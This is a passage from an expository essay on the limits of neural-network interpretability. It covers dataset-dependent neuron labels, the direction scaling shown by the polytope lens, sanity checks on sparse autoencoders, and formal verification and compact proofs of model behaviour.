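Each pattern would have made a plausible label if the researchers had used only one source. To measure how common this was, people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, some of them top examples and others drawn at random, without knowing which were which. Two people examined each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from individual neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Randomly weighted combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often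 as single neurons did, in 82% of sets. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space of activations. Within one dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction form a cluster, and they share a pattern because they are neighbours. In another dataset, the same direction leads to a different cluster. They call a concept local if it exists only as such a cluster. A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only within one dataset's region, while a global concept does so throughout the space.

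The ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in two different datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. A researcher who pooled the datasets in those cases would see only one of the patterns in the top ten.

Some meanings did survive the change of dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected from random ordering. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million expected if the datasets were unrelated and the groups randomly ordered. BERT therefore has some global directions,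 but most of the relationships visible in one dataset don't appear in all the others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues only suggest looking for similar effects in images, so the figures for BERT shouldn't be applied to image networks. The explanation could still apply to them. If a network groups similar images together, almost any direction would have coherent top images, and those from a collection of medical scans would differ from those from ImageNet.

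### How far a direction keeps its meaning

Many researchers now assign meanings to directions in the space of activations rather than to single units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and they usually assume that moving further along it means more of the same feature. If so, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number greater than one should strengthen every feature but leave the content unchanged.

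Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, found that a direction in a hidden layer doesn't keep its meaning when the activations are scaled up far enough. When they scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in a hidden layer, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". To see how this can happen, suppose a single activation a leads to a cougar score of 3a and a cheetah score of ReLU(5a − 6). At a = 1, the scores are 3 and 0, so the answer is "cougar". At a = 4, they are 12 and 14, so the answer is "cheetah". The direction in the hidden layer is the same in both cases, but at a = 4 a later unit has become active.

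Each direction would then have a range within which its label is valid, and Black and colleagues tried to find the limits of that range. They used linear regions, this time in the space of a layer's activations. Within each region, the remaining layers compute one linear function. They predicted that the network's answer would change where the scaled activations crossed many region boundaries.

The test partly supported this. When the researchers scaled the original activations down towards zero, the number of boundaries peaked about halfway. Untrained networks had no such peak. But when the researchers scaled the activations up, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, and the network still changed its answer. Dense boundaries therefore seem to mark at most the lower end of the range. The cougar calculation may explain why they can miss the upper end. The only boundary there is at a = 1.2,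 where the cheetah score starts to rise, but the answer doesn't change until a = 3.

Black and colleagues report that the new answers were often related to the old ones, as in the change from one big cat to another, which makes the failure less serious. They also found that directions extracted from a language model's activations by a standard method mostly had a single meaning across many linear regions. However, that check used activations from ordinary text, so it doesn't show that the directions keep their meaning at scales that no text produces.

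### Features of the data and features of the model

A label based on one set of inputs can fail on another. The essay on structure in activations mentioned earlier raises a different problem, which is that activations can contain regularities of the data that the network doesn't use.

As an example, the essay describes a model with two inputs, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats them as independent, but its activations still lie on a transformed version of the curve.

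For example, suppose that y = x² for every input in the data. One model computes 3x + y. A second doesn't use y and computes 3x + x². Both give 10 for the input (2, 4), and they agree on every other input in the data. A researcher can tell them apart by their outputs only by using a pair that never occurs in the data, such as (2, 0), for which the first model gives 6 and the second gives 10.

A related problem affects methods that minimise the number of active features used to describe each input. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. Such a method will produce four features, one for each kind of object, because then only one is active for each input, whereas separate colour and shape features would require two. The four features reproduce the activations perfectly but don't show that later layers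 use colour and shape separately.

As a remedy, the essay suggests including information about what later layers do with the activations, for instance from their weights. A common reply to the whole argument is that researchers can intervene by changing the activations along a supposed feature and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. If the model uses "red" as a feature, replacing it with "blue" should change its answer about colour but not its answer about shape. A regularity that the model doesn't use should fail this test. Research on sparse autoencoders, a popular way to find such features, gives an idea of how serious the problem is and how far interventions solve it.

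### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ z_1 × d_1 + z_2 × d_2 + … + z_m × d_m

where each d_j is a fixed direction and z_j is its strength for this input. There are usually many times more directions than units in the layer, and for any one input almost all the strengths are zero. During training, a program adjusts the autoencoder to make the approximation close while keeping few strengths above zero. Researchers then label each direction from the inputs on which it is active. Both the directions and their labels therefore depend on the data that produced the activations.

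Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the method on language models with random weights. The models came from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model wrote a description of what activated each of the autoencoders' directions, and the researchers scored each direction by testing whether its description could be used to pick out the words that activated it.

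In many cases, especially for the larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones on how easily their directions could be described. A control experiment kept the trained weights but replaced the numbers that represent each word with new random noise every time the word occurred. The scores then fell to about chance. These results are what one would expect if the scores largely measured structure in the text.

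The random networks' directions differed from the trained ones', though. Heap and colleagues measured whether each direction was active on a single word or on many. In trained networks, directions in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, directions in every layer were active on only one or a few words. So an autoencoder can find effects of training that don't show up in the usual scores. Heap and colleagues add that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly if the network only passes on the structure of its input.

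Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the directions kept their random starting values during training. In another, random values, together with a threshold, determined which inputs activated each direction. A third version let the directions move only up to a limit. The table compares ordinary autoencoders with these restricted ones on activations from trained language models.

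| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions match the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single directions identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is a problem for the reply about interventions, because changing activations along partly random directions worked about as well as using fully learned ones. A successful edit shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model uses it as a separate feature. Many combinations of directions can add up to nearly the same change in the activations. An intervention can also push activations to values that no input would produce, as in the cougar experiment, and the result may then be weak evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

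But one of the restricted versions is less random than it sounds. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8. A direction of length 1 can therefore be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with any given feature, so a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature would reflect substantial learning. This version's good results are therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than the good results of the versions with fully frozen parts.

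Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, made by adding up a few of 3,200 known features at a time in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were much more frequent than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four types found almost exclusively the most frequent features.

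This bias affects how well an autoencoder's description applies to new inputs. A feature that is rare in the sample contributes little to the average error, so training is unlikely to give it a direction. If the same feature is common in another source of data, the description will be least complete on the data it is now needed for. In the earlier toy-network experiment, the autoencoder's error grew when the inputs shifted, although the network stayed the same, which shows a similar dependence on the original data. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders generalised poorly from one task to another.

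Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in most of the scenarios they tested, tiny adversarial changes to a text could manipulate which concepts the autoencoder detected in a language model's activations, without notably changing the activations themselves.

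## Can a claim about a network be established for every input?

A trained network is a fully specified mathematical object. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any image, so a general claim about the network is a mathematical statement that might be provable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it peculiar that researchers study such an object by observation and experiment, as naturalists would. Even their own definition of a faithful explanation requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations closely on inputs from a particular data distribution. A proof does not need the distribution, but it still has to deal with the number of possible inputs.

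### Checking every input

If a network accepts few enough inputs, researchers can try them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each number has 113 possible values, so there are only 113² = 12,769 inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on all the others, where its accuracy came close to 100%.

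They also made a claim about mechanism, that the network adds numbers by rotating points around a circle:

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It uses several frequencies, each of the form w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k.
2. It combines these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which adds the two angles.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results over the frequencies. The c with the highest total is its answer.

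For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answer 2.59.

The score depends only on a + b − c, so the margin can be worked out by checking the 112 wrong values of that difference instead of running 12,769 tests. This proves that the idealised algorithm is right for every pair. The trained network only approximates the algorithm, so Nanda, Chan and colleagues had to measure how closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and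 cosines raised the loss, the penalty that training minimises, by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that this work still treats the hidden layer as a black box, because it describes the layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer computes one from the other. They don't consider even a complete list of a layer's outputs to be an explanation of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for modular addition. Testing a network on every input therefore establishes what it outputs but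 not how it computes those outputs, and a mechanism found in one network may be absent from another that passes the same test.

Testing every possible input is practical only for very small images. A 5 by 5 grid of black and white pixels has about 34 million versions, few enough to test. But a computer that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the 10^7,398 small colour images.

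### Following a range of inputs through the network

A proof can instead handle many inputs at once by keeping track of the range of values that each unit can take. Consider the small network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound is valid, but the true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the two terms separately, although they can never both be positive.

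The interval bound gets looser with depth. A network could take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, group the 1,024 values into pairs, replace each pair with f, and repeat this on the results until one number is left after ten layers. That number can't exceed 1, because f is the distance between its two inputs, but the interval bound doubles at every layer and reaches 1,024.

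There are two common ways to tighten such bounds. One is to keep a linear formula for each unit instead of two numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so

f(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact at the maximum. It is still loose elsewhere, such as when x1 = x2, where the line gives 1 but f is 0.

The other way is to split the inputs into cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is zero and f lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the first ReLU is zero and f has the same bounds. Splitting can remove all the slack, but n units that might be on or off can produce up to 2^n cases. No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because a ReLU network can encode any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes "x or y", and 1 − x computes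 "not x". Deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is then the satisfiability problem, for which every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Bounds are much easier to compute for small ranges. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.3, the first ReLU is always on and the second always off. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of f, from 0.3 to 0.5. This is a good reason to verify claims about the neighbourhood of one photograph rather than the whole input space.

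### What verification tools attempt

An annual competition shows the size of problem these tools are tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 benchmarks with 3,618 claims to prove or refute. α,β-CROWN, the winning program in both 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks. "Free inputs" are the values that can vary within a claim.

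| Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Inputs covered by one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Artificial two-input networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | A whole square |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Images near one photograph |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Images near one photograph |
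| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | One photograph with some or all pixels altered |

Each network in this list was proposed as a test, but programs may not have succeeded on it. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the benchmark organisers also removed the cases that a simple method could already prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) called verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats this.

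The image benchmarks cover a tiny part of the input space. For the vision transformers, each claim covers the images made by changing each pixel value in a photograph by at most one grey level. This neighbourhood contains at most 3^3,072 8-bit images, or about 10^−5,932 of all images of that size. Verifying the neighbourhoods of a hundred photographs raises the fraction to only about 10^−5,930. Each proof holds for every image in its neighbourhood, including adversarial ones that random sampling would miss. But the neighbourhoods are still a sample, because they surround photographs from a test set.

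For image recognition, it isn't clear what claim should be proved, so covering a larger range of inputs wouldn't solve the problem. In modular addition, a formula defines the right answer for every input, but no formula defines which of the 10^7,398 small images show a dog. Nobody can yet write down "this network recognises dogs" as a statement to prove. Robustness claims don't need such a formula, because they start with a photograph's label and assume that slightly altered versions should keep it.

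Some benchmarks use a generator to describe a broader set of images. In one, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and a classifier labels them. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that the classifier is right for every generator input in a given range. In another, the generator produces pictures of a vehicle on the road from five numbers. A successful proof covers a continuous surface of generated images, not just a sample, but it doesn't establish that the generator can produce every realistic image or that every image it produces is realistic.

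Even a valid proof can describe behaviour slightly different from the network's behaviour on a computer. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on an input very close to a boundary can depend on numerical details. Verifiers can also contain bugs. One benchmark includes deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

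Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to interpretations of language models. They considered variants of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms, and enclosed the resulting activations in a continuous region. They then proved an upper limit on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error anywhere in that region. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. But they could verify only two or three of the original sentence's 20 most active features as staying in the top 20 throughout the region. They put this down partly to the language model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the variants with a single synonym.

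Verifiers can't yet track a set of sentences through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region at each layer from sampled variants. The guarantee covers every point in each region, but the regions still depend on the sample.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verification programs rely mostly on a network's architecture and weights, without any account of what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an account could shorten a proof about all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so they could also test the models on every one and compare the results with their proofs. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

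A single attention layer weighs the four numbers, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

Their cubic proof, so called because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses the fact that the attention layer computes a weighted average. They proved that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on a more complicated one. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only these sequences cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention works, for instance by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case within the group.

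| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers and assume the worst case | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Group the numbers, and crudely bound the error of an approximation to the path that bypasses attention | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

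The networks and their true accuracy are the same in every row. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, but their simplifications don't match the network exactly. The proved accuracy falls because a proof has to assume that the resulting errors reduce accuracy as much as possible.

Gross and colleagues see the accumulation of small errors as a central obstacle. The attention calculation involves a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation to the whole product is accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. For example, if 10,000 independent errors each have size 1 and a random sign, the size of their sum is typically about 100, but the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there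 is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would again require an assumption about which cases are typical.

Their networks had no hidden layers of ReLU units. Yip and colleagues analysed such a layer for addition modulo 59, in networks that average the two points on the circle. The average of two points at angles wa and wb lies in the direction halfway between them (or exactly opposite), so the hidden layer has to double this angle to get w(a + b). Yip and colleagues found that each hidden unit contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral with the required value. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so they could bound it for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without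 running the layer on each pair. They used a modest standard, counting a bound as informative if the possible error was smaller than the integral itself.

A proof of this kind also tests the explanation behind it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to networks that learn more general operations, such as combining permutations. The researchers proved tight bounds on accuracy for the networks they understood, in much less time than running every input would take. They could not do so for other networks, and this showed them that their explanations of those networks were incomplete. Interventions had given results in the expected direction even for a network that could not be using the proposed mechanism. A tight bound therefore supports an explanation more strongly than a successful intervention does, but a loose bound is weak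 evidence against it, since a partly correct explanation can also lead to a useless bound.

Nobody has yet scaled this approach to a network that recognises photographs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores proofs based on a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder with features that span several layers, but leaves open how best to turn its analysis into a formal proof. A crosscoder learns its features from activations on data, so a proof for every input would also have to bound the crosscoder's error on inputs unlike that data.

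### Reading the parameters

Olah treats the same problem as one of understanding rather than proof. He argues that nobody can understand a network by exploring its input space point by point, because the volume of that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (the curse of dimensionality). He mentions two ways around this, studying toy networks with few inputs or studying the neighbourhood of a single data point. The first corresponds to enumeration and the second to verification around photographs.

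Olah's own answer is to read the parameters, as in his comparison with a compiled program. A network with 3.8 million parameters accepts as many images as any other network with the same input size, but it can be described by just 3.8 million numbers. He expects reading a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and warns against hoping for a simple recipe.

A finite description can still be hard to use. A ReLU network can encode a short logical formula, yet finding an input that satisfies the formula may take exponential time. Programmers can use such descriptions because people wrote most programs in an orderly way, but it is an assumption that training also produces order.

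Olah himself also cautions that a weight has meaning only through the activations it connects, just as the instruction "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Someone reading a network has to divide its activations into meaningful parts, much as a programmer has to work out which parts of a computer's memory form separate variables. This is difficult because many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah notes an exception for transformers that have only attention layers, where one can describe all the operations directly in terms of the inputs and outputs. Gross and colleagues used networks of this kind, which helps explain why they could learn so much from the weights.

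Even when researchers know what every input means, the right way to break down a network's weights may not be obvious. Transformers can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and when researchers analysed their weights with the waves that had worked for addition, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from using the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents, 2 and 4, and get 3^6 = 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Rewriting the weights in terms of such exponents leaves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Knowledge of the task, rather than a larger sample of inputs, made the weights readable.

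### Do the data come back in?

Researchers usually use photographs to work out what deep units in image networks mean, so reading the parameters seems to depend on a sample after all. Photographs can suggest a hypothesis without limiting where it holds, as long as the final argument covers every input. Gross and colleagues, for example, used statistics and approximations to find the mechanism, but their proofs don't depend on how they found it. The sample matters more when the hypothesis contains a word like "snout" that can only be defined by the photographs.

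Changing the architecture can postpone the problem. A bilinear layer has no ReLU, and each of its units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. One such unit might compute (x1 + x2) × (x1 − x2), which equals x1² − x2². In general, any weighted combination of these units can be rewritten as

λ_1 (e_1·x)² + λ_2 (e_2·x)² + …

where each e_i is a fixed pattern with the same shape as the image, all the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and λ_i is the pattern's weight. Researchers can calculate the patterns from the parameters alone. The formula is exact for photographs, static and adversarial images alike. It also answers questions about every input: among images of length 1, the highest possible output is the largest λ, and the corresponding pattern produces it.

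This works so well because the inputs to the layer are pixels, whose meaning is known. Adding a second bilinear layer produces products of four pixel values. A small colour image has about 3.7 trillion different such products, so a direct formula is no longer readable and one again has to find meaningful intermediate parts. Which patterns matter in practice still depends on the photographs, because a pattern with a large λ may hardly overlap with any of them. The method also doesn't explain existing networks built from ReLUs.

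Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The word "needs" brings the data back. Suppose a layer copies two pixels unchanged, so that its outputs are x1 and x2. If only one pixel is ever bright at a time, the natural parts are "copy the first pixel" and "copy the second pixel", and each input needs just one. If the two pixels are always equal, a different split is simpler:

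- One part sends the average, (x1 + x2)/2, to both outputs.
- The other part adds (x1 − x2)/2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

On these data the second part always contributes zero, so a method for identifying necessary parts would classify it as unused. The choice of parts therefore depends on the data as well as the network, much as it does for methods that analyse activations.

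But the parts still add up to the actual weights. For the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, the first part gives (½, ½) and the second gives (½, −½), which sum to the correct output, (1, 0). A description of activations can omit whatever the sample didn't contain, with no sign that anything is missing. A complete decomposition of the weights includes the apparently unused part, even weights that training never changed, so researchers can work out which inputs would activate it.
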